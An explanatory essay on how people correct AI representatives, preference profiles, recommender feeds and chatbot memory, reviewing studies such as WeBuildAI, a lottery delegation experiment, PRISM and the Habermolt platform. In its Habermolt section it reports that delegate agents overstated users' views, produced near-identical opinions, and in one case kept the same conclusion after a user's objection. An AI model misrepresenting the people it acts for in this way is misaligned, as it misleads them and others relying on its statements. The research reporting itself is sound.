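Ramos, Rahmani and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles*, built a working version using reviews of films and hotels. Their system first found the features that mattered most to each reviewer, such as "pool" in hotel reviews, by giving every feature f a score:

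U(f) = |r(f)| × cov(f) × sig(f)

Here r(f) is the reviewer's average rating of items with that feature, on a scale from −1 to 1. The coverage cov(f) is the share of the reviewer's items that had the feature, and sig(f) reduces the score when there are too few consistent ratings to be sure. A language model received reviews mentioning the five highest-scoring features and wrote a profile of up to 200 tokens (about 150 words). A second, smaller model then learned to use the profile and an item's title to predict how many stars the reviewer would give the item.

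On the film data, the predictions were about as accurate as those of matrix factorisation, a standard method based on vectors. They were off by an average of 0.68 stars, compared with 0.69 for matrix factorisation, which did slightly better on a measure that penalises large errors more heavily.

To test editing, Ramos and colleagues took 200 users whose profiles expressed no preference about some feature and had a language model add a liking for it. They then had the recommender rank 100 items with the feature and 100 without. For every feature they tried, items with the feature took a larger share of the top ten places after the edit. But no real user edited anything, and every edit added a liking, so the test doesn't cover Ana's case, where the unwanted entry is a dislike. The average rating in the data was 4 out of 5, so most profiles contained no dislikes, which Ramos and colleagues acknowledge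 made it difficult to add one.

In September 2026, Mamie and van den Bergh, in *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, repeated the work with the same profiles and got similar accuracy. They then looked more closely at what an edit does by replacing a one-sentence profile about romantic comedies with one naming crime and mystery thrillers as the user's favourite genre. The system scored 110 romances, 110 action films and 110 crime films under each profile. The change raised predicted ratings by 0.09 stars for crime films, 0.07 for action films and 0.06 for romances, and the differences between genres were not statistically significant. Crime films rose an average of four places out of 330, which was not significant either.

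A prediction for user u and item i can be written as

rating(u, i) = c + a(u) + b(i) + g(u, i)

where c is a constant, a(u) is how generously this user rates everything, b(i) is how well everybody rates this item, and g(u, i) is the match between the two. Only g can put crime films above romances for one person and below them for another. When Mamie and van den Bergh scored 24 items for 25 real profiles, a accounted for 48.5% of the variation in predicted ratings, b for 35.5% and g for 16.1%. With titles alone, as in the original system, g fell to 4.1%. The text did affect the predictions, then, but mostly by moving all of them up or down together, which leaves the order unchanged.

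The model might not have understood the new sentence. A further test checked this by changing the model's internal activity directly until a readout of the user's apparent taste switched from 6% crime to 100% crime. The crime films still moved by no more than 0.2 places.

The researchers traced the problem to the model's training task. The training data included only items that people had chosen and then reviewed, with no examples of items they would not have picked, so the model could predict ratings well enough without matching tastes to content. As a result, it learned little about a person's taste that the person could edit. When it had to find one film a user had liked among 99 others they had never reviewed, it did worse than a list of the most popular films, and no better than chance when it had the films' descriptions. A vector-based method trained to rank items did much better on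 the same data.

These findings don't strictly contradict the original ones. Mamie and van den Bergh swapped short invented profiles, whereas Ramos and colleagues added a preference to longer generated ones, and a small effect could show up in the top ten without moving the average rank much. Still, the later study gives good reason to doubt that users could steer this system by editing the text. Mamie and van den Bergh blame the training objective rather than the text, and expect that training the model to rank items would help. Until someone tests that, people can read their profile and see what they might want to change, but changing it may have no effect.

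### Corrections that last

A correction can also fail later, when the system looks at the same evidence again and draws the same wrong conclusion. *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in Tempo, a program that infers people's long-term goals from screenshots of their computer use. In Tempo's hierarchy, clicks and scrolls form actions, actions form activities, and activities support "strivings", the pursuits a person keeps coming back to.

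Users can rewrite a goal or activity, move an activity to a different goal, merge two entries, or remove one. The program flags entries that a user has rewritten or moved, includes them as constraints whenever it makes new inferences, and blocks any automatic update that would rename, merge or delete them.

Sapkota, for example, noticed that Tempo had listed building professional visibility as one of their goals. The hierarchy showed that this goal was based partly on an activity about engaging with the lab community, which was based on messages about research-ethics paperwork. When Sapkota removed the activity, the program refiled the messages under research and merged two of the goals. Without the hierarchy, Sapkota would have had to search hundreds of screenshots for the relevant ones.

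Fourteen people used Tempo for a week and then rated and edited the results in the lab. They rated 80% of the inferred goals positively for accuracy, compared with 79% for a version with no hierarchy or background questionnaire, so the extra structure barely improved the accuracy of individual goals. It made much more difference to editing. With the hierarchy, 93% of participants thought they could see well enough how the system had reached its conclusions, compared with 43% when they saw only goals and screenshots. The two displays showed goals from different versions of the system, which may explain some of the gap. But participants' comments support the result, since they could often tell from raw screenshots that a goal was wrong but not why.

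Some couldn't say what should replace it, either. One participant wanted the program to offer a few alternatives, since "I don't really know what the goal is myself". Several others accepted goals without checking the evidence because they liked how the goals sounded. Ana would face both problems. She may recognise that "opposes any rise" is wrong and still not know how large a rise she would accept. If the profile calls her "community-minded", she may like the label and accept it without checking.

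Participants edited only once, at the end of the week, so the study couldn't show whether their corrections made later inferences more accurate. A protected correction can also become outdated, like any other entry. If Ana had confirmed in May that she always takes the stairs, a rule against changing that entry would have kept it in place after her knee operation in June. Sapkota and colleagues suggest that future systems ask people to revisit old goals and point out when new behaviour no longer fits those goals.

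### Building the voter oneself

In all these designs the system writes the first draft. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) gave people a larger role by having them build the models that would vote for them. The researchers worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Staff chose the recipient of each donation by hand, sometimes more than 100 a day, and 20% of the organisations were receiving 70% of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm that would share food more fairly, but that might mean longer drives for volunteers, and the staff weren't sure how to balance the two.

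The 23 participants included staff, donors, volunteers and people from recipient organisations. The researchers used earlier interviews with people in these groups to choose the algorithm's factors. These included travel time, the size of the recipient organisation, poverty and income in the area it served, and how long ago it had last received food.

Participants first answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two possible recipients should get a donation. From the answers, a program learned each participant's weight for every characteristic of a recipient. A recipient's score is β·x, the sum of the characteristics in x, each multiplied by the participant's weight for it in β. The method allows for inconsistent answers by assuming that people usually, but not always, choose the recipient with the higher score.

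In a second session, participants wrote their own rules by assigning points to different levels of each factor, then tried the rules on a few cases. This sometimes changed their minds. One volunteer, who had favoured large organisations in some answers and small ones in others, decided while writing the rules that size shouldn't matter. Thirteen people then answered another 50 to 100 questions so the program could relearn their weights.

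Finally, participants compared the two models. They answered 50 new questions. The researchers showed them graphs of both models, labelled only X and Y, and every case where the models disagreed with each other or with the participant. A researcher worked through the scores for each case on paper. Of the 15 people who got this far, ten chose the learned model and five chose their own rules.

Across the 14 participants with complete results, the learned models matched an average of 83% of the new answers, and the written rules matched 78%. Results varied widely between participants. One participant's learned model matched 56%, little better than guessing, while the same person's rules matched 80%. Many of the learned models were built last, so they may have done well partly because they reflected people's latest thinking.

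People didn't always choose based on accuracy. A man who ran a shelter and food pantry picked his own rules, which matched 76% of his answers, over a learned model that matched 90%, because he trusted the principles he had worked out more than his reactions to individual cases. A staff member's rules favoured poorer areas, but her answers put more weight on travel time. She chose the learned model because she thought it reflected what mattered in practice. Predictive accuracy could not have settled either case, since both people were deciding which of their own judgements should count.

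Once the models were built, each one ranked all the eligible organisations for every donation, and the program combined the rankings with the Borda count, a voting rule that awards points by position. If there are m options, the one in position k gets m − k points. In an example from Lee and colleagues, one voter ranks three options a, b, c and another ranks them b, c, a. Option a gets 2 + 0 = 2 points, b gets 1 + 2 = 3 and c gets 0 + 1 = 1, so b wins.

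Almost all participants thought some groups should have more say than others. Averaging their suggestions gave staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. The algorithm only recommended the top twelve organisations, and a member of staff made the final choice. Participants liked this because staff might have information that the models couldn't include. One participant gave the example of a recipient who loves peaches and makes peach pies.

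Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,760 past donations. Its allocations scored 42 on the Gini index, compared with 68 for the staff's actual decisions. A score of 0 means every organisation gets the same number of donations, and 100 means one gets them all. The algorithm also sent more food to poorer areas and cut the median trip from 6.15 miles to 5.5. Because this was a simulation, it can't show how recipients or drivers would have responded. It also tested the group's decisions rather than each person's vote.

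The comparison session is the most promising part of WeBuildAI as a way of contesting a model. Participants could see which decisions each model would get wrong, so they didn't have to judge a list of weights in the abstract. That took several sessions per person with a researcher present, and the problem involved only about eight factors. Participants couldn't register an objection about anything else, like the peach pies. After the models were combined, the screen showed each group's average ranking of an organisation, so participants couldn't use it to check how their own model had voted. The people who ate the food had no models of their own.

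### Ana deletes one line

Suppose repairing the lift and replanting the courtyard would add €5 a month to each member's charge, while insulating the roof would add nothing. In September, before the vote, Ana deletes "opposes any rise in the monthly charge" from her profile. The effect of the deletion depends on how the system stores her preferences.

If the profile is a list of separate entries, deleting the line leaves the others unchanged. The representative then has no information about how Ana feels about the charge, and might guess. She would do better to replace the line with "would accept a modest rise for the lift". The system should also record that she rejected the original, or it may misread her April interview again and put the entry back. If it had already used that entry to infer another, such as "prefers the cheapest contractor", the second entry will remain unless the system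 records where it came from.

In a free-text profile, the same preference might read, "Ana is careful with money and opposes any rise in the monthly charge, so she would put off repairs to the lift." Ana can delete the clause about the monthly charge, but the rest still suggests that she would vote against the repairs. Free text does make it easy to add a condition, though, such as a limit of €10 a month. Whether the representative acts on the new wording depends on how it was trained, as the reproduction of the film recommender showed.

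If the profile consists of learned weights, there is no line to delete. Imagine a simple model like those in WeBuildAI, which gives the roof 4 points, the courtyard 3 and the lift 2, and subtracts 0.6 points for every euro added to the monthly charge:

- Roof: 4
- Lift and courtyard: 2 + 3 − (0.6 × 5) = 2

The representative votes for the roof. The closest Ana can come to deleting the line is to set the weight on the charge to zero, which gives the lift and courtyard 5 points and changes the vote. But a weight of zero means that she wouldn't mind a rise of €500, not that her view is unknown. A weight of 0.1 might suit her better, since the lift and courtyard would still win by 4.5 to 4, but few people could choose that number without seeing its effect.

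The other weights may need to change as well. If the lift was always part of the more expensive option in the questions Ana answered, the program couldn't distinguish a dislike of the lift from a dislike of the cost. It may have recorded part of any objection to higher charges as a low score for the lift. Reducing one weight would then correct only part of the error. In a large neural network, a preference may be spread over so many weights that Ana could not adjust it by hand, and she would have to give the system new examples to learn from.

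Separate entries are therefore the easiest to delete cleanly, and text is the easiest to qualify. Learned weights can capture trade-offs that Ana would struggle to put into words, but she needs help to correct them. A system could combine the formats, as long as it showed her which of them determined the vote. Whatever the format, it would help her most to see, before she saves the change, how her representative would vote on the cooperative's budget with and without the line.

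## Is it better to tell the system what you want or to show it?

Ana can correct her representative in writing, as when she says she would accept a modest rise for the lift. She could also correct it by choosing between two budgets, each shown with its monthly charge. Economists call what people say they want a stated preference, and what others infer from their choices a revealed preference. Ana's profile could hold both kinds, and they may conflict.

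### Thirteen lotteries and a written instruction

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, the economists Keaton Ellis and Wanying Huang compared the two methods by having people gamble for small sums. Participants first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, such as a certain $2 or a 50% chance of $4. With those choices still in view, they spent at least a minute writing instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. They then answered 13 new but similar questions, without knowing that the researchers would score the agents against these answers. One agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, received only the person's earlier choices, while another received only the written instructions. Participants' bonuses could depend on a decision by either agent, which gave them a reason to take both tasks seriously.

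Among 147 American adults, the agent given the choices matched 75% of the new answers and the agent given the instructions matched 71%. That gap is small, about half a question in 13. Guessing would match 50%, and a standard economic model fitted to each person's choices matched 76%.

The participants' instructions seem to have been the weak point, rather than the agent's reading of them. Ellis and Huang had the agent use each person's instructions to predict the choices that person had just made, and it got only 69% right. They also had Claude write a description of each person from the 13 choices. An agent using that description matched 74% of the new answers, about as many as an agent using the choices themselves. So text could hold the information, but participants often left it out. The model that writes the description also matters. When GPT-5.4 both wrote the descriptions and made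 the predictions, the descriptions did no better than the participants' own instructions.

### A preference that is hard to write down

Some people's choices follow a pattern that few would think to describe. Two of the questions went roughly like this:

- $3 for certain, or an 80% chance of $4
- a 25% chance of $3, or a 20% chance of $4

The lower pair is the upper pair with every chance of winning cut to a quarter. Expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk, assumes that a person gives each prize a value u and picks the lottery with the higher average value. If winning nothing has a value of zero, someone takes the certain $3 when

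u(3) > 0.8 × u(4)

Multiplying both sides by a quarter gives 0.25 × u(3) > 0.2 × u(4), so the same person should prefer the 25% chance of $3 to the 20% chance of $4. But many people take the certain $3 from the upper pair and the chance of $4 from the lower one. This is one of the reversals associated with the economist Maurice Allais, who challenged the theory in 1953. In another, people change their choice when both lotteries lose the same chance of the same prize.

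About three quarters of participants showed at least one pattern of this kind or its mirror image. For the rest, instructions and choices worked about equally well. Each additional pattern lowered the match rate by 4.4 percentage points for the agent with instructions, but by only 2.2 for the agent with choices. If someone writes "I play it safe", that fits their choice in the upper pair but not in the lower one. To cover both, they would have to notice the reversal and state it as a rule, whereas a list of their choices already includes it.

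The scoring somewhat favours learning from choices over written instructions, because it tests predictions against more choices. Suppose a participant writes "always take the higher average payout" and then doesn't. The study counts the instruction as a bad prediction, but it may describe how that person would like to choose. A delegate should probably copy what the person actually chose, while a trustee might follow the instruction.

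### Choosing the weaker method

Participants also decided which agent would act for them, and 59% chose the one with their past choices. 35% of participants picked the agent that represented them less well. Those who trusted their instructions expected the agent using them to do better by 7.3 percentage points, but it did worse by 4.1. When explaining their decision, 77% of participants mentioned the AI's ability, but only half mentioned their own ability to communicate.

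When given both the instructions and the choices, Claude matched 72% of answers, fewer than with the choices alone. The two sources pointed to different lotteries in a quarter of the questions. In those cases, Claude followed the instructions 66% of the time, although they were less accurate, while GPT-5.4 split almost evenly. If Ana corrected her representative by choosing a budget, it might still follow an old sentence in her profile instead.

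People can also misjudge what drives their choices in more familiar tasks. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026) asked 50 people which of two emails they would rather have AI help them draft. Participants ranked urgency as the most important factor, but the effort of writing the email predicted their choices and urgency did not. Weighting the factors by what participants said predicted 57.7% of the choices, weighting them equally predicted 58.9%, and weighting them by behaviour predicted 61.3%. The paper calls the mismatch a "complete preference inversion", which is too strong, since participants ranked effort only just behind urgency.

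### What people asked for and what they rewarded

Chatbot answers differ in many more ways than lotteries, which differ only in a few numbers. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed PRISM, a public dataset collected in late 2023. Its 1,396 participants stated how much seven qualities of AI responses mattered to them, then rated 29,347 responses from 21 models. On a scale of 0 to 100, they gave helpfulness an average importance of 90, factuality 89, safety 81 and reflecting their own values 54.

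Length had the strongest link with the ratings, though the survey didn't ask about it. Among answers to the same prompt, those that were one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) longer scored 5.6 points higher out of 100. The same increase in relevance to the prompt was linked to 3.7 more points, and the same increase in the use of lists and headings to 1.9 more. Answers with refusals or disclaimers scored lower. Cautious phrases made almost no difference, even though people said safety was important.

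Counting caution phrases was a poor test of whether people knew their own preferences, because those phrases had little to do with how safe participants thought an answer was. Chen and colleagues compared several ways of measuring the seven qualities. When they used features of the text, such as counting names and numbers as a sign of factuality, people who prioritised a quality did not reliably reward it more. The average effect was 0.09 rating points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.25. But people who prioritised a quality did give relatively higher ratings to models that other participants had found strong on it. So a representative told to "be factual" could fail someone who sincerely wants factual answers by measuring factuality the wrong way.

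Specific requests were easier to connect to people's ratings. People who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings, but their relative priorities among the seven qualities had no detectable relationship with the weight they gave length.

The researchers then tried to predict which of two answers a person would rate higher in a conversation the model had not seen. A model with no information about the individual was right 65.8% of the time. They added different kinds of personal information to it:

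| Information added | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Stated priorities, linked to text features | −0.23 | −0.45 to 0.00 |
| Stated priorities, linked to others' views of each model | 0.02 | −0.11 to 0.17 |
| Written wishes for an AI | 0.06 | −0.01 to 0.13 |
| Written feedback on other conversations | 0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| The person's own past ratings of each model | 0.13 | −0.04 to 0.30 |
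| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 | −0.85 to −0.26 |

Written feedback was the only addition with an interval entirely above zero, and it produced about one more correct prediction in 770. Even that gain could be luck, because the researchers made 12 such comparisons without adjusting the intervals for this. A better general model with no personal information gained 1.11 points (0.73 to 1.52).

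Showing did little better than telling here. Using each person's other ratings to estimate how much they valued each text feature lowered accuracy by 0.02 points. People differed consistently, especially in how long they liked answers to be, but half had six conversations or fewer, too few to estimate one person's tastes reliably. Choices may have been more useful in the lottery experiment because the researchers built its pairs around particular trade-offs, while PRISM participants rated whatever answers the models produced.

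### What choices leave out

Observing more of Ana's choices would give a better estimate of what she tends to do, but she may not want her representative to keep doing all of it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host might reasonably refill it, while the guest is hoping somebody will take it away. In their model of online media, the user's impulsive side moves on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it, and the reflective side decides whether to continue only when it doesn't. A longer session can mean either that the user is getting more value or that impulse is making more of the decisions, so a company that judges by session length alone could make users worse off even if it only wants them to be happy.

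Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) tested this with news articles in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*. They trained models on 898 people's ratings of how much they "actually" and "ideally" wanted to read each article. New participants then received an article chosen to fit one kind of preference or the other. Where the two recommendations differed, 52% of people offered the "actual" article chose to read it, against 40% of those offered the "ideal" one, and its readers enjoyed it more. But readers of the "ideal" article felt better off for having read it, rating the benefit 3.9 on a seven-point scale, against 3.2 for the "actual" article. A system trained on clicks would have favoured the "actual" articles. The benefits are also self-reported, and some people may have given higher ratings to articles they felt they ought to value,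 such as personal finance tips rather than a paternity scandal.

Choices can also reflect mistakes or circumstances. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) lists five conditions that make choices a poorer guide to a person's true interests: passive choice (such as keeping a default), complexity, limited experience, marketing, and costs and benefits that arrive at different times. Limited options create a similar problem. A person who takes the stairs because the lift keeps breaking down would seem, from behaviour alone, not to need it.

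Even a considered choice may not reveal the reason for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises the economist Amartya Sen's argument that people act on commitments, such as habits, traditions and moral principles, as well as on concern for their own welfare. Ana might vote for the lift because her knee hurts or because she thinks the cooperative owes it to an elderly neighbour. Her vote doesn't show whether she would still want the lift if her knee recovered.

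A Dutch survey shows that people's reasons for their choices can change what a system infers about their values. Residents of Súdwest-Fryslân divided 100 points among six energy policies and could explain their choices in writing. In *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) used the responses to rank five values for each person, including cost-effectiveness and protection of the landscape. The method that used only the points ranked cost-effectiveness first or joint first for everybody, because it linked that value to all six policies and any division of the points counted in its favour. Nobody asked the residents whether the rankings were right, but a method that also used the written reasons agreed with human judges 2.6 times as often as the points-only method. The judges had also read those reasons, though,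 and the comparison covers only the cases where both judges gave the same answer, 45% of those they both assessed.

### Designing the correction screen

Neither the lottery experiment nor the PRISM analysis tested people correcting an existing profile, but together they suggest that a correction screen should ask about specific options. A slider for how "cost-conscious" Ana is would probably reveal little about her vote. The screen would reveal more by asking her to choose between the roof with no rise in the charge and the lift and courtyard for €5 a month, then repeating the question at €10. It should also vary the projects and the cost separately, to distinguish a dislike of the charge from a dislike of the lift.

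The representative could then draft a sentence from her answers, such as "Ana would pay up to €8 a month for the lift", and let her edit it. This would spare her the task that the lottery players found hard, and still give her an entry she can read and qualify. But a draft can sound right and be wrong, as Fell's participants found with their energy agents. The system should therefore test the sentence against a few of her choices that it did not use for the draft, and show her the result. It could test her own wording in the same way, so she wouldn't have to guess which method represents her better.

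When something Ana has told the system conflicts with a choice she made, the system should show her both and let her explain. She might have changed her mind, chosen carelessly, or had no better option. She should be able to keep a choice in the record but tell the system not to learn from it, as the guest might with the crisps. Liscio and colleagues propose a version of this for public consultations, in which the system first approaches people whose choices and reasons conflict most. In a simulation, this improved the estimates no faster than approaching people at random. That result concerns whom to ask first when time is short, and Ana would still benefit from being able to explain a conflict in her own profile.

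### From lotteries to politics

Ellis and Huang chose lotteries partly to exclude two known reasons why people's words and choices diverge: impatience for immediate rewards, and the wish to give a respectable answer. The second is hard to exclude in politics. People also make few political choices that a system could learn from, so a screen would have to rely on hypothetical ones. A hypothetical vote has no consequences, and Ana may choose the answer that makes her look good, just as she might when writing a sentence. Moral judgements can also change between occasions, which makes a few quick choices a riskier basis for a lasting correction.

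The closest evidence comes from WeBuildAI, the food-donation study by Lee and colleagues. There too, models learned from people's choices predicted their later answers somewhat better than the rules those people had written, but people didn't always pick the more accurate model to represent them. Someone betting a few dollars has less reason than those participants to care about anything besides accuracy.

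A system also can't assume that tastes learned from everyday requests will hold when the subject is political. In PRISM, the reward for longer answers was 1.7 points higher in conversations about controversial topics, and the penalty for refusals was 1.2 points smaller. Ana's representative has to write comments as well as vote. Her choices might be enough for it to pick the right budget, but the neighbours who read its comments want to know why she supports the lift, and it needs her words to explain that.

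## Do people use these controls, and do the controls work?

A correction screen helps Ana only if she opens it and the change takes effect. Many of the editable profiles described so far were prototypes, and people tried them because a researcher asked them to. Public products give a better idea of what people do unprompted. They include a platform for AI representatives, several recommender systems, and chatbots that remember their users.

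### Eight people out of 91

The most direct evidence comes from *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026), which describes the platform on which people's agents deliberate for them and what its early users did. An agent first interviews its user in a casual chat and decides what to save in its memory, a free-text document that it draws on in every deliberation. For each deliberation it joins, it writes an opinion of two to four sentences. A user can send the agent to a particular question, in which case it first interviews them on that topic. Otherwise, it looks through the open deliberations on a schedule the user sets and joins any for which it judges its memory sufficient. Users may not know about most of the deliberations their agent has joined.

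Agents can also read everyone's opinions and propose a consensus statement for the group. Every agent ranks all the proposed statements, and the platform chooses a winner by the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares the options two at a time. Suppose forty agents rank statements A, B and C. A beats B by 25 to 15, B beats C by 24 to 16, and C beats A by 22 to 18, so each statement loses to one of the others. The Schulze method also counts indirect wins, and the strength of a chain of wins is the smallest winning vote count in it. A beats C through B with a strength of 24, more than C's direct 22 against A. B beats A through C with a strength of 22, less than A's direct 25 against B, so A wins.

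When someone proposes a new statement, the platform puts it in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents move it. So part of a ranking in Ana's name could be a placeholder that neither she nor her agent chose.

Users can edit their agent's memory, opinions, rankings and proposed statements, or withdraw an opinion. The platform recalculates the winner after each edit. Because users aren't there when the agent acts, the platform emails them weekly. A language model compares each action the user hasn't yet reviewed with the agent's memory and scores the risk that it misrepresents the user. The email starts with the riskiest action and links to the page where the user can change it. This check can catch actions that conflict with the agent's memory, but it can't catch errors in the memory itself. If the memory of Ana's agent wrongly included "opposes any rise in the monthly charge",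 the check would rate an opinion opposing a rise as low risk.

When Low and colleagues wrote, the platform had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions in 140 deliberations. Only eight of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through a platform-hosted agent had ever revised one.

Users probably had reason to revise their agents' opinions, because the opinions were so alike. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in each deliberation were, using a score where 1 means two texts match completely. The 766 opinions that hosted agents wrote on their own averaged 0.745, while the 33 that followed an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 autonomous opinions began "Technical safety governance is". Agents with longer memories didn't write more distinctive opinions. Opinions from agents that users ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, weren't more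 distinctive either, scoring 0.747.

This looks like the pattern in Peng and colleagues' digital twins, whose answers stayed close to the model's own. But people can hold similar opinions, and those who complete an interview may already have more distinctive views. Thirty-three opinions is also a small sample, and similarity is only an indirect sign of whether an opinion was wrong.

A few users did tell their agents what was wrong, and Low and colleagues sorted their 15 critiques into three kinds. Some agents had overstated a view. One user, for example, changed the description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. Other agents had committed the user to one position when the user wanted to acknowledge several. One had written in such expert prose that its user couldn't follow it.

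The platform's instructions may have caused the overstatement. They told agents to open with a clear claim and avoid hedges such as "however", so an agent would probably leave out Ana's "if we can manage that".

The critiques came from 12 exchanges between a user and an agent, nine of which ended with the user saving a new version. In one of the other three, a user pointed out that Soviet central planning had failed. The agent conceded this in its rewrite but still reached the same conclusion about world government, and the user gave up. About half of the critiques came after the researchers emailed people once with a selection of risky actions to review, so users would probably have sent fewer without that email.

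### Old statements keep their mistakes

When Habermolt's users corrected an opinion, the change mostly carried over to the agent's memory, and so to anything it later wrote on its own. It didn't change what the agent had already said elsewhere. Suppose Ana's representative has said in three of the cooperative's discussions, on the annual budget, the reserve fund and the balconies, that she opposes any rise in the charge. If she corrects the first, the claim remains in the other two and still counts towards their results until she finds and edits each one herself. As Low and colleagues point out, this problem gets worse the more an agent does for its user. Few people have run into it so far because few correct anything.

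The platform can't simply rewrite the old statements, because a correction doesn't show why the user made it. If the representative misread Ana in April, everything it wrote on that basis was wrong from the start. If she changed her mind in September, the earlier statements were accurate at the time, and she might want to update only the discussions that are still open. Low and colleagues suggest asking people, when they make a correction, whether the representative got it wrong or they have changed their mind.

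A platform would also need to know which statements a mistaken memory had affected, and a single block of free text can't show that. *MemoSync* (2026) describes a tool that traces these effects for coding agents. After each turn, the tool uses a separate copy of the conversation to review every memory the agent received and report whether the agent violated it, or whether it shaped what the agent did, didn't apply, or had no visible effect. In one example, a stored rule required amounts of money in whole cents, and the tool detected that the agent had written 12.5 for an order of $12.50. The user made the rule compulsory for the next turn, and the agent wrote 1250.

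It would be much harder to tell whether the entry "community-minded" had shaped a comment about the courtyard than to check whether a number is in cents. But even an imperfect list of the comments influenced by a mistaken entry would save Ana from searching through all of them.

### What happened after people pressed the button

Recommender systems have let users correct them for much longer. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* reports an experiment, run from December 2021 to June 2022, that tested whether YouTube's controls worked. Volunteers installed a browser extension that randomly assigned each of them to one of six groups. Five groups saw a "Stop Recommending" button on videos. In four of these, the button sent YouTube one of its own signals: "Dislike", "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" or "Remove from watch history". In the fifth, the button did nothing. The sixth group had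 no button. The researchers counted how often YouTube recommended videos similar to ones a person had rejected. Research assistants classified about 44,000 pairs of videos, and a model trained on their judgements estimated the rest.

All four signals worked to some extent. According to Engadget, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%, "Dislike" 12% and "Not interested" 11%.

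Mozilla set a demanding standard. If someone rejected one horror video, every similar recommendation afterwards counted as a failure, even if the person kept watching horror. Mozilla's *Quantitative study* acknowledges that later viewing might justify some of these recommendations, and that one press of the button perhaps shouldn't suppress a whole topic. In the group whose button did nothing, only about 2.3% of later recommendations were similar to a rejected video.

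Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) got a very different result with automated accounts in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*. Each account watched videos on a topic and then tried one method of removing that topic from its recommendations. Repeatedly pressing "Not interested" removed 88% of the unwanted recommendations from the homepage but had little effect on the suggestions beside a video. Much of the gap between 11% and 88% is probably because the automated accounts pressed the button persistently, whereas Mozilla's volunteers pressed it when they felt like it and otherwise watched what they liked.

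*When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens on TikTok when someone stops pressing the "Not Interested" button. The researchers copied one account's viewing history to others, so that several accounts could start from the same point and then behave differently. In a first test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that marked them "Not Interested", which was about the same as for a new account. In fifteen later, longer runs on cooking, fitness and sports betting, the button worked significantly better than skipping in ten.

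After 200 videos, some of the accounts went back to watching the topic. When an account had only skipped the topic before, it returned in 11 of the 15 runs, meaning the account saw significantly more of it than one that kept skipping. When the account had used the button, the topic returned in five. Kaplan and colleagues stress that automated accounts with a single interest don't behave much like people, so these rates may not apply to ordinary users. But the result raises the same problem as a revision on Habermolt. Someone who starts watching betting videos again may have changed their mind, or may be slipping back into a habit they had asked TikTok to help them break.

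### Feeds that take written requests

Since late 2025, several platforms have let people describe what they want in words. Instagram introduced a page called Your Algorithm in December 2025 and had extended it to the whole app, in English, by June 2026. According to Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025), the page shows an AI-written summary of the topics that shape a person's recommendations. The person can add topics or ask for more or less of one. Posts recommended because of a listed interest carry a label such as "From Running", which people can tap to change their preferences. They can therefore see why a post was recommended and respond while looking at it, which Habermolt's weekly email can't offer.

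Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) describes a control on Threads, another Meta app. Users write a public post that begins "Dear Algo" and says what they want to see more or less of. The request lasts three days. That suits someone avoiding spoilers for a television show, but a person who wants to stop seeing diet advice would have to post a new public request each time the last one expired.

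YouTube lets some users in the United States write a prompt to create a separate feed on their home page. The feed expires after 30 days without use. Social Media Today reports that the company later raised the limit from one such feed to eight. A custom feed sits beside the main one and doesn't correct it, although the videos a person watches there may influence the main feed too. EU law requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling, but users can't make Meta's version their default, according to Bits of Freedom's *We filed a complaint against Meta* (2025).

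The companies' descriptions of these features give no figures for how many people use them or how much their feeds change. In Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* (2025), a reporter tried the feature informally and found that Instagram seemed to respond quickly, although it labelled a skiing clip as snowboarding. An experiment like Mozilla's, in which some people's requests are discarded, would show how much of that impression is due to the feature. Such a test matters because Mamie and van den Bergh's film recommender also accepted written preferences but barely reordered its recommendations.

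### Who writes a chatbot's memory?

A chatbot's memory is more like Ana's preference profile than a video feed is, because it holds sentences about the user that affect later answers. The user rarely decides what goes into it. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries from a group of 80 people who had obtained their data from the company and donated it. Only 4% of the entries followed a request to remember something. The researchers searched for words like "remember" and "save", so they could have missed requests that were worded differently, but *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports nearly the same share, 4.64%, among 7,051 memory updates.

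Dash and colleagues found that 84% of the entries ChatGPT wrote were directly grounded in what the user had said. An entry can still mislead if it records a passing interest as a lasting one. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who tries silly requests on chatbots and didn't want a fondness for dogs in pelican costumes to affect later requests about work. Dash and colleagues also found that 52% of the entries contained psychological information, such as a fear of failure over major career decisions. A user might not know whether to accept or delete an entry like that, which is harder to check than a job title.

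*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) summarises earlier research in which people saw what advertising and social media systems had inferred about them. They were often surprised, and some used the display to change entries.

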